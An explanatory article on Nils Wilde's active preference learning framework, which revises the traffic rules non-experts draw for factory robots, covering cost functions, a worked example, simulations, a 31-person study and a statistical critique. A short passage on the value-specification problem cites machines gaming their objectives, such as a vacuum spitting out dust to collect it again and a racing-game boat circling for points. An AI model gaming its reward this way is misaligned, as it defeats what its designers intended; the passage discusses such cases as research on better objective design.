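# Nils Wilde's framework for improving user specifications of robot behavior

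## Why the rules people give robots need revising

Nils Wilde's framework for improving user specifications is a method for correcting the traffic rules that a non-expert gives to a mobile robot. It belongs to human–robot interaction, the study of how people direct, supervise and work beside robots. The framework is set on a factory floor shared by pedestrians, vehicles with human drivers and self-driving transport robots. On a map of the floor, a supervisor draws one-way and two-way roads for the robots to follow, areas for them to avoid and zones where they must slow down. These rules and the journeys the robot has to make form the specification. The robot then plans each journey, such as from the charging area to the far end of the assembly line, within these rules. The supervisor can't see from the map how much travel time each rule adds.

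The robot can avoid obstacles without these rules, but they add context that a map of walls and free space lacks, such as which aisles are for vehicles and where people would rather not meet a robot. Without them, the robot takes the fastest route, which may cross a busy walkway and look unpredictable to the people on it. However, a rule drawn with one journey in mind applies to every journey through the same area. A one-way road that keeps traffic orderly near a loading dock can send a robot coming from the other side on a long detour. Safety regulations require some rules, but many others are preferences, and a supervisor might give some of those up after seeing how much longer they make the robot's trips.

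In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (*International Journal of Robotics Research*, May 2020), Nils Wilde, Alexandru Blidaru, Stephen L. Smith and Dana Kulić built a system to find out which rules need revising and tried it on 31 people. All four were then at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, and Kulić was also at Monash University in Melbourne. The article combines two pieces of the group's work from 2018: a drawing interface with measures of how good a set of rules is, and a learning method they had tried only in simulation, on one journey at a time.

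Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and OTTO Motors, a maker of self-driving vehicles for factories and warehouses, paid for part of the research. Trained staff currently design such traffic rules, according to an OTTO white paper cited in the research, and the framework is meant to let people without that training do the job. In his doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, Wilde (2020) also thanks Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, then OTTO's parent company, for his involvement and for insights into the problems the company's robots face in practice.

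Wilde finished his doctorate at Waterloo in 2020, stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow until August 2021, and then worked at TU Delft in the Netherlands until 2024. He is now an assistant professor of computer science at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada, according to his faculty profile there (*Dr. Nils Wilde*) and Smith's page at the University of Waterloo (*Research Group*).

### Costs, hidden weights and choices

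A planning program uses a cost function, a formula that gives every possible route a number, and picks the route with the lowest number. The simplest cost function counts seconds of travel. Wilde and colleagues add a weight for each drawn rule that the route breaks. They also measure the weights in time, so a weight is how much time breaking the rule must save for the user to accept it.

Suppose a route that obeys every rule takes 90 seconds, while a shortcut at full speed through a slow zone takes 60. If breaking the speed limit there matters as much to the supervisor as 20 seconds of travel, the shortcut counts as 80 seconds and the robot should take it. If it matters as much as 45 seconds, the shortcut counts as 105 and the robot should take the longer route. The drawing is the same in both cases. Driving along a road in the marked direction has a negative weight, so the planner may accept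 a somewhat longer route to stay on the road.

The weights are called hidden because the supervisor never writes them down. The framework assumes that they exist and govern the supervisor's choices. This is a strong assumption about how people think, since it treats a person's feelings about a dozen rules as a sum in seconds, but it makes the problem tractable. Asking for the weights directly would fail with most users, because few people could say how many seconds an avoidance area beside the break room is worth. Most could, however, look at two routes on a map, one of them half a minute faster but breaking a speed limit, and say which they prefer.

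Active preference learning turns such choices into information about the weights. The system shows the user two options, the user picks one, and the system rules out the weights that contradict the choice. In the example above, picking the shortcut shows that the supervisor's weight on the slow zone is at most 30 seconds, and refusing it shows that the weight is at least 30. The method is "active" because the system selects each question. Wilde and colleagues relate it to older research on preference elicitation, which treats every possible cost function as a hypothesis and every pair of routes as a test. Each answer eliminates the hypotheses that predicted the opposite choice.

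In an example from the article, a user has marked a small map with roads, slow zones and avoidance areas, and the robot's first route obeys all of them but is roundabout. After the user answers some questions, the revised specification gives less weight to one slow zone and three roads, and in effect drops a one-way road. The robot now cuts through open floor and arrives much sooner, but it breaks one speed limit and one road rule.

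The system starts with every rule at full strength and relaxes one only when the user's answers support doing so. A robot could therefore start work immediately on routes that follow all the rules, then switch to a faster route when the user prefers it. All but one of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative to the route their own rules had produced.

### Why the authors ask about routes

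Wilde and colleagues explain why they did not use other existing ways of telling a robot what to do. One is to write the objective by hand. In reinforcement learning, an expert supplies a reward function that scores the robot's behavior, and the robot learns behavior that earns a high score. Researchers have trained mobile robots and simulated soccer players this way. Wilde and colleagues object that writing a reward function usually takes expertise and can be unintuitive. In the factory, the supervisor would have to supply the weights, which are hard to specify.

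A person can also show the robot what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task and the system works out which reward function the expert seems to be maximizing. This approach is the closest to the Waterloo method, and Wilde and his coauthors describe recovering the importance of rules as an analogous problem. They object that some tasks are impossible to demonstrate (nobody can steer a whole swarm of robots by hand), that others take great skill, and that a system may need too many examples to be practical.

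Most of those objections come from other kinds of robot, and they have less force on a factory floor, where one person can steer one vehicle by remote control, as participants in the Waterloo study did. A better objection in this setting is that a supervisor who does not know that a slow zone adds half a minute to a trip will also respect it when driving the robot, so the demonstration will repeat the error in the drawn map. The route question shows both travel times on the screen, next to a list of the rules that each route breaks.

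More recent research has found a related weakness in demonstrations. People can attend to only so much at once, so someone teaching a robot arm to carry a knife across a kitchen may steer well clear of the stove but be careless about the distance to other people. The system in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) estimates from the demonstrations which aspects of the task the teacher neglected. It then asks preference questions about those aspects and tells the person what to look at when answering. In simulation, the better-informed starting point beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when questions were few. In a study with people, the starting point and the explanations each improved the result. Demonstrations and choices can therefore work well together, and the Waterloo framework combines a drawing with choices in a similar way.

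Users can also write instructions in a formal specification language. In linear temporal logic, for example, a user can tell a robot to visit regions A and B, then go to C, and finish at D. Other researchers have built graphical and plain-English interfaces so that users don't have to write the notation. But the user still has to get the instructions right before the robot moves, and Wilde and colleagues consider rich, precise instructions difficult to give in advance and prone to inaccuracy. Some methods can repair a specification. Kris Hauser described one in 2014 for maps on which obstacles block every path, which looks for the fewest obstacles to remove. The factory supervisor's mistake is harder to detect because the robot can usually obey all the rules, only slowly, so no contradiction reveals the problem. The user has to decide whether the rules are worth the delay.

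Asking users to choose between routes also has drawbacks. Each answer carries little information compared with a full demonstration, and someone must first decide which features of a route are worth learning about. In earlier work on preference learning, researchers often chose those features themselves; Dorsa Sadigh and others used five in 2017. The Waterloo system takes its features from the user's own drawing, which suits factories because every floor is different, but it means the questions cannot replace the drawing. Wilde and his colleagues also did not test the rival methods side by side, so their case for route choices over demonstrations or formal languages rests on argument and earlier literature.

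### The value-specification problem

The supervisor faces a small, practical case of the value-specification problem, the difficulty of stating an objective for a machine so that pursuing it gives people what they want. The traditional illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his family. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites Midas alongside examples of machines, including a vacuum cleaner that spits out dust to collect it again and a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes the race.

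Their remedy is to treat the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as the definition of it. In their running example an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. None of the maps she has in mind contains lava, so her reward function does not penalize it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive straight through the first lava it meets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot ask, in effect, what else Alice could have meant. They assume that a designer tends to write down objectives that work well in the environment she had in mind:

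P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in that environment)

The expected true reward is what the robot would earn, by the designer's real standards, if it followed the stated objective in that environment. The number β represents the designer's competence. The higher it is, the more the stated objective can be trusted to produce good behavior there. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula then gives the probability of each objective Alice may have intended, given the one she wrote. On maps without lava, an objective that forbids lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior, so both remain plausible. A cautious planner scores each route by whichever plausible objective rates it lowest, so it goes around lava.

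Wilde's system can be read in the same way, with the drawn rules as a first statement that later evidence may revise. This is an interpretation, since Wilde and colleagues present their article as research on human–robot interaction and do not cite *Inverse Reward Design*. However, Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design*, was the external examiner of Wilde's thesis.

Unlike Alice, who left something out of her objective, the supervisor typically included too much or stated it too firmly. The two methods also use the original statement differently. Inverse reward design treats the written objective as data from which the system infers the designer's wishes. In the Waterloo framework, a drawn avoidance area means that crossing it can never count as a benefit, but the system learns how bad crossing it is only from the user's choices.

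When in doubt, Alice's robot plays safe, whereas the supervisor's robot asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to dealing with badly stated objectives.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) took that step in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, and their method is the closer parallel. In their example, Alice is adjusting a program that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She tunes the program until it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, then stops. Because the program never wrongly chose an overnight flight during tuning, she forgets to penalize them, and the next time it buys one. Knowing her favorite flight was not enough to prevent this. The method instead has her choose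 between two objectives that both ignore layovers, one of which would buy a poor $6 overnight flight and the other a better $8 daytime flight. Her choice shows that she minds flying at night more than paying the extra $2.

For the same reason, a supervisor's drawing is not enough, and a choice between two imperfect routes adds to it. The drawing identifies the route that breaks no rules, but not which rule should give way first, or for how many seconds. Comparing two flawed routes bears directly on that. Mindermann and colleagues found that choosing repeatedly from small sets of objectives gave better behavior in new environments than a single choice from the full range, after as few as five questions. However, they simulated the person answering and asked about whole reward functions, which they admit can be hard to compare. The Waterloo group asked real people about routes on a map that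 those people had marked up themselves.

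## Turning drawn rules into weights, one choice at a time

The system first converts the factory map into a graph, a network of points joined by links called edges, because a planning program can't search a drawing directly. Each edge runs in one direction and is labeled with the time the robot needs to travel along it. Parallel edges can join the same two points, one for each speed. In a slow zone, for example, one edge takes the normal time and the other takes twice as long, and a robot that obeys the speed limit uses the slower one.

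Each drawn rule marks a set of edges and attaches a hidden weight to them. An avoidance area marks every edge inside it, while a slow zone marks only the full-speed edges. A one-way road becomes two constraints in the planner, a penalty on edges that run against the traffic and a reward on edges that run with it. A two-way road becomes four constraints because it counts as two opposite lanes. Ten two-way roads therefore produce 40 weights, not counting any other rules in the drawing.

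Wilde and colleagues give a route P the cost

C(P) = φ(P) · w + t(P)

Here t(P) is the travel time, w is the list of weights, and φ(P) lists how many marked edges the route uses for each constraint. The product φ(P) · w is the sum of each count times its weight. The slow-zone example in the previous section counted the weight once for the whole trip, which is right only if the route uses a single marked edge. Using five edges inside an avoidance area adds a penalty of five times its weight, so cutting across the middle is worse than clipping a corner. A weight also means little apart from its graph, because a finer grid would put more edges in the same area.

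Every rule starts at full strength. For a penalty, that is the sum of the travel times of all the edges on the map, which is more than any detour could take, so the first route obeys all the penalty rules if any route can. Rewards need a tighter limit. If the reward for following a road were greater than the travel time, each lap of a loop would lower the total the planner minimizes, and it could send the robot round in circles forever, much like the boat in the racing game. Wilde and colleagues therefore keep the reward per edge just below the travel time of the shortest edge on that road. Driving along such an edge then adds almost nothing to the total, which helps explain why the first route can be so roundabout.

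### What one choice rules out

The system shows the supervisor the best route so far and one alternative for the same journey. It shows only two because comparing many options is more demanding. The user model is strict: the supervisor always prefers the route with the lower cost. If the supervisor chooses route i over route j, then C(Pi) ≤ C(Pj), and rearranging the two costs gives

(φi − φj) · w ≤ tj − ti

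The left-hand side is the extra rule-breaking the supervisor accepted, multiplied by the hidden weights. The right-hand side is the time the chosen route saves in return. As in the slow-zone example, turning down a faster route gives a minimum instead of a maximum.

With only two rules, every possible pair of weights is a point on a plane, and each answer divides the plane with a straight line. The true weights lie on one side of the line, so the system discards the other side. The algebra is the same with 40 weights, though nobody can picture the result. The points that remain after every cut form the feasible set. Because all the cuts are straight, the set has no dents or holes, so the system can learn a lot about it from its corners.

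### A worked example

Wilde works through a small example in his thesis. Every link on the map takes one unit of time to travel, and the user has drawn two avoidance areas that cover one link each. Three routes matter.

| Route | Travel time | Rules broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 8 | none | 8 |
| P1 | 4 | rule 1 and rule 2 | 4 + w1 + w2 |
| P2 | 6 | rule 1 | 6 + w1 |

At the start, each weight can be anything from 0 to 8. The range stops there because a penalty of 8 already makes any route that breaks a rule worse than P0. The user first compares P0 with P1 and chooses P1, so 4 + w1 + w2 ≤ 8, which gives w1 + w2 ≤ 4. Next the user compares P1 with P2 and chooses P2, giving up two units of time to keep the robot out of the area that rule 2 protects. So 6 + w1 ≤ 4 + w1 + w2, which gives w2 ≥ 2.

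The two answers narrow the possible weights (w1, w2) to a triangle with corners at (0, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 4). Its area is 2, compared with 64 for the starting square. The answers don't determine either weight exactly, but the costs at the corners show that the system can stop.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Cost of P0 | Cost of P1 | Cost of P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
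| (0, 4) | 8 | 8 | 6 |

P2 has the lowest cost at every corner, sometimes tied with another route. Every other point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the difference in cost between two routes at that point is the same weighted average of their differences at the corners. So no route has a lower cost than P2 anywhere in the triangle, and further questions would shrink the triangle without changing what the robot does.

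### Why the questions come to an end

An equivalence region is a set of weights that all make the same route best. In the example, P2 is best whenever w1 is below 2 and w2 is above 2, so its region is much larger than the final triangle. Two supervisors in the same region can answer some questions differently. Suppose Ana's weights are 1 and 2.5, and Ben's are 1 and 7. P1 costs 7.5 for Ana and 12 for Ben, so only Ana prefers it to P0. Both should still end up with P2, which costs 7 for both.

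A map has a finite number of routes between two points, so there are finitely many regions. When a user prefers route i to route j, weights that make j the best route can't be the true ones, so the system rules out j's whole region. If the user likes the two equally, the true weights must give both routes the same cost, which also narrows the search. The system never proposes weights from a region it has already tried, so it eventually runs out of regions. Wilde, Kulić and Smith used this argument in *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning Through Interaction* (2018) to prove that, with enough questions, the algorithm finds a route that is best for the user.

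In the worst case, the system has to ask about every route between the start and the goal, and the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the map. A theorem about networks in general gives a better limit when there are few rules. Chillara, Gajjar and Raja (2026) proved in *Shortest Paths with Linear Edge Weights* that on a network with n points and d shared weights, at most n^O(d log n) different routes can be shortest as the weights vary. The O in the exponent stands for "at most a constant times". The Waterloo cost function has the form the theorem requires, so the limit also applies to the number of equivalence regions.

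However, the limit grows exponentially with the number of rules the supervisor draws. On some floor plans, the number of routes that could be best also grows exponentially. If a corridor has 20 avoidance areas in a row, each with its own way round, any combination of areas may be worth crossing, depending on the weights, so more than a million routes could be the best one. The system would rarely need a million questions, because one answer can remove many regions at once, but the proof guarantees only that each answer removes at least one.

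Checking whether to stop is hard too, because the feasible set can have exponentially many corners as the answers accumulate. Wilde proves that fully describing even one equivalence region is computationally intractable, since it can require comparing a route with every other route on the map. His program therefore tests one set of weights at a time instead of mapping the regions. For each set, it plans a route and checks whether the travel time and the counts of broken rules match those of an earlier route. In simulation, the program limited the corner-by-corner search to 50 steps, so the proof of optimality does not strictly apply to the program Wilde ran.

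### Finding the next route to show

A real supervisor will answer a few dozen questions at most, so the choice of alternative route matters a great deal. One method starts at the weights of the best route so far and moves from corner to neighboring corner of the feasible set until it finds a new route. This can waste effort because many rules lie far from the journey, and changing their weights doesn't affect the route.

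The group preferred a minimum-vertex search, which first tries the feasible weights with the smallest total. When the rules carry only penalties, these weights give the rules as little importance as the user's answers so far allow, and the resulting route is usually fast. If the user has already seen that route, the program picks a rule the route breaks and looks for weights that make that rule as important as possible while keeping the others low. If that also fails, the program goes back to moving from corner to corner.

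In the worked example, the smallest weights, (0, 0), produce P1. They are still the smallest after the user accepts P1, so the program has to try other weights. Raising the weight of rule 2 to the maximum the first answer allows gives (0, 4), for which the best route is P2. This means users who care little about the rules can get a much faster route after one answer, but those who care a lot will start by rejecting proposals. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) later selected questions to reduce the largest error the robot could make.

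### Tests on simulated users

Wilde tested the version that handles one journey at a time on the layouts of real industrial facilities, with a graph of 3,646 points and 12,456 edges and a limit of 30 questions. A program simulated the user and chose between routes by calculating their costs from weights that were hidden from the learning algorithm.

He first invented three kinds of user. A "low-trust" user drew 20 rules of varying importance, a "moderate" user drew 10 of moderate or high importance, and a "high-trust" user drew only 4, all important. The algorithm settled on a route after five to eight questions for each kind of user. The low-trust user gained the most. The best route was more than 80% better than the rule-obeying one, measured by the user's own cost function, which covers more than travel time. For the high-trust user, the rule-obeying route was usually already the best.

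He then drew the weights at random between zero and a set fraction of the full-strength penalty. The table gives the reduction in cost compared with the rule-obeying route. The number in brackets is the number of questions until the algorithm settled.

| Number of rules | Weights up to 0.5% of full strength | Weights up to 5% | Weights up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.9% (7) | 22.3% (9) | 8.1% (4) |
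| 10 | 27.6% (6) | 26.1% (9) | 9.7% (12) |
| 20 | 38.1% (11) | 33.5% (11) | 15.4% (11) |

Quadrupling the number of rules less than quadrupled the number of questions needed, probably because many of the added rules didn't affect the journey. Across all the trials, the learned route was better than the rule-obeying one 57.4% of the time. The minimum-vertex search helped mainly in the early rounds. In the second round it had the better route in 27% of trials and the corner-by-corner search in 10%, and by the ninth round the two always tied. Finding new weights took between 22.5 and 54 seconds per round on average, which is a long time for a user to wait.

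The gains were largest for simulated users who barely cared about their own rules. At 0.5% of full strength, a rule is worth only 0.5% of the time the rule-obeying route takes, so ignoring it is nearly always right. The simulated users also followed exactly the cost function the algorithm assumes, so the tests are good evidence that the search is efficient but don't show whether people choose routes this way.

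### Many journeys, one set of weights

A factory robot makes many different journeys, and the 2020 article extends the method to cover them. The system now chooses which journey to ask about as well as which route to show. For each journey, it uses the minimum-vertex search to find an alternative route and compares its travel time with that of the current best route. It then asks the supervisor about the journey whose alternative would save the most time. The two routes shown therefore tend to be very different in early questions and similar in later ones. Because the calculation is slow, the version that Wilde and colleagues tested on people compared only five randomly selected journeys before each question.

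All the journeys share one list of weights, so the system combines every answer in a single feasible set. An answer about one journey can then change the route for another, which Wilde and colleagues call passive learning. Suppose the supervisor lets the robot speed through a slow zone on its way to the assembly line to save 30 seconds. If the shortcut uses one marked edge, the weight of that zone is at most 30. On a trip from the loading dock to storage, speeding along the same edge would save 40 seconds. That saving is greater than any weight left in the feasible set for the zone, so the robot switches to the faster route, although the system never asked the supervisor about that trip.

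Passive learning lets a few answers improve many routes, which matters when the supervisor can be asked only 20 questions, as in the study. But it depends on a rule being equally important throughout its zone. A supervisor may have accepted speeding on the way to the assembly line because few people walk at that end of the zone. The model has one weight for the whole zone, so it can't represent a difference between one end and the other.

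If the budget runs out while the feasible set still contains weights that lead to different routes, Wilde and colleagues take the feasible weights with the largest total, which they describe as a conservative choice. In the slow-zone example the weight stays at 30, so on another journey the robot will speed to save 40 seconds but not to save 20. At exactly 30, the routes the supervisor accepted and rejected have the same cost. The 2018 version avoids this kind of tie by requiring the preferred route to have a lower cost by a small margin.

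Taken literally, the formula for the final weights is not conservative about roads. Rewards are negative numbers, so choosing the largest possible value would set the reward to zero on any road that no answer had affected. Wilde and colleagues may have meant the strongest weights rather than the numerically largest, but they do not explain how their program treated rewards at this step. Removing road rewards could shorten some trips without any answer from the user to support the change.

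Revision can also make a trip longer, because the system minimizes cost, and a slower route can have a lower cost if it follows a road the supervisor likes. Wilde and colleagues illustrate this with a direct route that obeys every rule and a longer one that enters an avoidance area but follows a road. Suppose the direct route takes 50 seconds and the longer one 55, with road rewards worth 20 seconds and one marked edge inside the avoidance area. At full strength, the penalty for the area keeps the robot on the direct route. If an answer about another journey then shows that the area's weight is at most 10 seconds, the longer route's cost is at most 55 − 20 + 10 = 45, below the direct route's 50, and the robot switches to it. The trip now takes five seconds longer and crosses an area the supervisor had marked to avoid, even though the supervisor may never have seen the two routes side by side.

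## Judging whether the revised rules are better

Revising rules can have unwanted side effects, so the results need checking, and the supervisor's own opinion isn't enough. In *Assessing User Specifications for Robot Task Planning* (2018), Blidaru, Smith and Kulić had untrained users write rules for a robot in a shared warehouse. The users restricted the robot in many different ways, generally struggled to make their rules efficient, and could not correctly judge how well they had done.

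The 2018 study also introduced numerical measures that compare a map that includes the user's rules to the same map without them. Blidaru then revised the measures for the larger study with Wilde, according to Blidaru's master's thesis, *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks* (2019). Wilde credits this part of the research entirely to Blidaru.

### Time ratio and entropy ratio

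The time ratio is the average travel time under the rules divided by the average travel time without them. Suppose a robot makes three journeys, which take 40, 60 and 100 seconds without rules and 60, 60 and 180 seconds under the supervisor's rules. The averages are 66.7 and 100 seconds, so the time ratio is 1.5. If revising the rules cuts the last journey to 130 seconds, the ratio falls to 1.25.

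The task version of the ratio covers only the journeys the robot has to make, and the global version covers every pair of points on the map. The global figure is less informative because it includes areas that no robot visits and many pairs of points so close together that the rules hardly affect travel between them. Both versions count each journey once, however often the robot makes it. The lowest possible value is 1, which is also the value when the supervisor draws no rules.

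The second measure, the entropy ratio, concerns what the rules provide in return for the delay: a robot whose movements people can predict. At each point on the graph, every exit gets a share p in proportion to 1 divided by its cost, where the cost is the travel time plus any weights. The entropy of the point is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

This number is high when the exits are about equally good and low when one is much better than the rest. The entropy ratio is the sum of this number over all points on the marked map, divided by the same sum for the unmarked map.

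At a point with two exits of one second each, the exits have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is 1. If an avoidance area with a weight of 8 covers one exit, it raises that exit's total from 1 to 9. The shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.47. If the user's answers later reduce the weight to 2, the shares become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy rises to 0.81. The robot then has more freedom, so its next move is harder to guess.

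Adding rules can raise the entropy, although Wilde and colleagues write that it always lowers it. Deep inside an avoidance area, every exit carries the same penalty. On an unmarked map, exits of one and three seconds have an entropy of 0.81. A penalty of 100 on each raises those values to 101 and 103, which makes their shares almost equal and brings the entropy close to 1. By this measure, a robot has the most freedom deep inside an area it is supposed to avoid. A strict slow zone doubles the time of every exit inside it, so the shares don't change. The ratio therefore depends mostly on roads and the edges of zones. It is at best a rough guide to how predictable the robot looks to someone on a walkway, and the researchers did not test it by having bystanders guess where a robot would go next.

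### A study with 31 people

The researchers recruited 21 men and 10 women through mailing lists. Twenty-four of the 31 belonged to Waterloo's engineering faculty, 22 had or were pursuing a graduate degree, and six knew something about robot motion or urban planning. Ten were repeat users who had worked with the system once before, for example in the pilot phase, and the other 21 were novices. None of these details indicate experience as a factory supervisor, and the group was planning a web version of the study to reach people who work in industrial facilities.

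Each session took about an hour. After a video and some practice on a smaller map, participants saw the floor plan of a simulated facility, adapted from a real one, with labels for the loading docks, storage, assembly line, robot charging area, break rooms and busy pedestrian areas. The robot had to be able to reach every area except the break rooms, and it could never cross the assembly line. Participants were told that the robot could already avoid obstacles and get around without any rules, and that they could draw as few or as many rules as they liked. They drew between 10 and 38, with an average of 21.

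Participants then answered up to 20 queries. In each, they chose between two routes and rated how acceptable both were, and at every third query they explained their choice. At the end, they steered the robot themselves and could break their own rules. During the study, they also filled out questionnaires about how well they thought they had specified the robot's behavior.

### What the participants chose

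Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative, but this is weak evidence, since a person who tossed a coin at each of 20 queries would refuse every alternative only about once in a million sessions. The rates are more informative. On average, participants chose the alternative in 44% of queries, and for 62% of the journeys they saw, they rejected the original rule-obeying route at some point. The system picks the journeys with the most time to save, so these were not typical.

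People who drew more rules tended to accept alternatives for a larger share of their journeys. That share had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the number of rules and 0.60 with the number of constraints in the planner. Random choices would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some evidence that people's choices reflected what was on the map.

The two measures moved in opposite directions:

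| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Task time ratio, average | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Task time ratio, standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Entropy ratio, average | 0.881 | 0.914 |
| Entropy ratio, standard deviation | 0.064 | 0.046 |

Journeys that would average 100 seconds with no rules would average 181 seconds under the original rules and 155 under the revised ones. This 14.4% reduction in travel time removes about a third of the delay that the original rules caused. On the global version of the ratio, the reduction was 11.8%. The rise in the entropy ratio means that the robots became less predictable. Both changes in the averages were statistically significant. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that looser restrictions may not always be desirable and treat them as a trade-off for faster trips.

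Novices and repeat users started with similar median time ratios, but some novices' rules caused far longer delays. After revision the two groups were much more alike, and novices had gained significantly more. Novices accepted alternatives only slightly more often than repeat users did. Drawing many rules was linked to accepting alternatives among novices, but not among repeat users. Wilde and colleagues conclude that repeat users understand the effect of their rules better and draw them more carefully. They suggest using the measures to identify expert users, whose rules could count for more when several people share a robot.

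Ten people who had used the system once are weak evidence for that. The researchers did not assign anyone to be a repeat user, so people who came back may have differed from the novices to begin with. In a group of ten, a rank correlation also has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a correlation as strong as the one in the whole sample could easily go undetected.

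Participants also completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average was 69 and the median 75, because two very low scores pulled the average down. The average falls in the second-highest quarter of 2,324 earlier surveys, but below their mean of 75 for graphical interfaces. Novices and repeat users gave almost the same scores, so people could use the interface without much experience.

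Participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behavior after drawing the rules, after answering the queries and after driving the robot. The average was between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 each time. The ratings barely changed after the revision, although it shortened the robots' trips by 14%. After the queries, participants with more constraints tended to rate themselves lower (a correlation of −0.65), which Wilde and colleagues take as a sign that the process helped users understand the effect of their rules. They don't report this correlation for the ratings made before the queries, so these users may have been just as critical from the start.

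### Did the worst rules gain the most?

Wilde and colleagues emphasize that the people with the least efficient rules benefited most. As evidence, they report a correlation of −0.88 between a participant's initial time ratio and the change in it, meaning that participants who started with higher ratios tended to see larger drops. Most of this strong correlation follows from arithmetic, because the change is itself calculated from the initial ratio.

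The change is the final score minus the initial score, so the initial score appears on both sides of the correlation. Medical researchers have run into the same problem. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that the drugs worked best in patients with very high pressure, but the pattern disappeared under a more appropriate analysis, according to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) give the general formula in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, which deals with recovery after a stroke. If x is the initial score, y the final score, r the correlation between them, and σx and σy their standard deviations, then

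correlation of x with (y − x) = (r σy − σx) / √(σx² + σy² − 2r σx σy)

Suppose the initial and final time ratios had nothing to do with each other, as if someone had written the 31 final ratios on slips of paper and dealt them out at random. Then r is 0, and the reported standard deviations give

−0.43 / √(0.43² + 0.22²) = −0.43 / 0.483 = −0.89

This is almost exactly the published figure of −0.88. With standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.22, no value of r can produce a correlation weaker than −0.86. The published figure fits both an r of about 0.1, which would mean that revision almost completely reordered the participants, and an r of about 0.8, which would mean that they largely kept their order. The correlation therefore adds almost no information beyond the fall in spread.

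The fall in the spread of scores is itself a real result. Goldsmith and colleagues cite an old argument by the statistician Oldham that scores don't bunch together unless something causes them to. The Waterloo group checked the fall with a test meant for two separate groups of people, although the same 31 people supplied both sets of scores. A test for paired scores leads to the same conclusion with these figures.

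The spread may have shrunk because of how the time ratio is measured, however. Goldsmith and colleagues also warn that the limits of a scale can squeeze scores together, and the time ratio can't go below 1. A participant who started at 1.2 could improve by at most 0.2, while one who started at 2.6 could improve by 1.6. Almost any method of relaxing strict rules would probably help the slowest specifications most. A smaller spread also doesn't mean that participants ended up with similar rules, because two people can both have a time ratio of 1.5 while sending their robots through completely different parts of the building.

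### Whether shorter trips are what people wanted

A lower time ratio can't show that the revised rules suit the user better, because relaxing rules that start at full strength tends to shorten trips whatever the user cares about. Deleting every rule would have cut the average time ratio by 45%, from 1.81 to 1, without any input from users.

Wilde and colleagues argue that participants accepted rule-breaking routes because they hadn't realized how much their rules would slow the robot. But the instructions described the rules as "meant to guide the robot's behavior" and said that roads would encourage travel in one direction and discourage it in the other, while the system treated the rules as nearly unbreakable. A participant who had meant a slow zone only as a suggestion could accept the shortcut without learning anything new, and the initial 1.81 would then overstate the delay the participant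 had asked for. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations, though almost half the participants said they wanted to change their rules during the queries, which suggests that many were surprised by what they saw.

Their request also suggests the most useful comparison to add, since all 31 participants went through the same process. A second group could have seen the travel times and then edited their drawings freely for as long as the first group spent answering queries. If their robots had become just as fast, the learning algorithm would have added little beyond showing people the delay. A third group could have chosen between randomly selected routes, to test whether the system's way of picking queries matters with real users.

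Some of the 14.4% comes from routes that participants never saw, because the task time ratio covers every journey in the scenario, including those that only passive learning changed. It is unclear how the final weights treat road rewards, but that treatment may also have contributed to the 14.4% and may have made some robots less predictable.

Measuring satisfaction directly is harder. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned objective without already knowing the true one. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compares three measures of success. The first is how closely the learned weights match the person's true weights. The second is how well the robot performs, judged by the true weights, when it follows the learned ones. Both require the true weights, so they work only with simulated users. The third,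 log-likelihood, measures how probable the person's answers are under the learned model. It doesn't require the true weights, but the number means little by itself and is mainly useful for comparing methods. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a metric that compares a person's preferences between sets of robot behaviors with the preferences that a reward function implies.

The Waterloo sessions could have included a simple version of this idea. After the last query, the researchers could have shown each participant the original and final routes for a few new journeys, without saying which was which, and asked which they preferred. They did collect ratings of how acceptable each route was, which is close to a measure of satisfaction, but the article does not report them.

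Participants' choices are better evidence than the time ratio. When they accepted an alternative, they could see both routes, both travel times and the list of broken rules, on a map they had marked up minutes earlier. For most of the journeys they saw, they preferred another route to the one that followed all their rules. They also didn't simply choose the faster route, since they rejected 56% of the alternatives even though the system was looking for large time savings. However, they were choosing for a simulated building where the robot would never meet a pedestrian, and the screen showed how much time they would save but gave no measure of what the broken rule had protected.

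Wilde and colleagues consider the framework validated and expect that it could improve even rules written by experts and reduce the need for training. They say the revised specification is substantially faster after only 20 queries, but not necessarily the best one for the user's hidden preferences.

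## When answers mislead or a rule is missing

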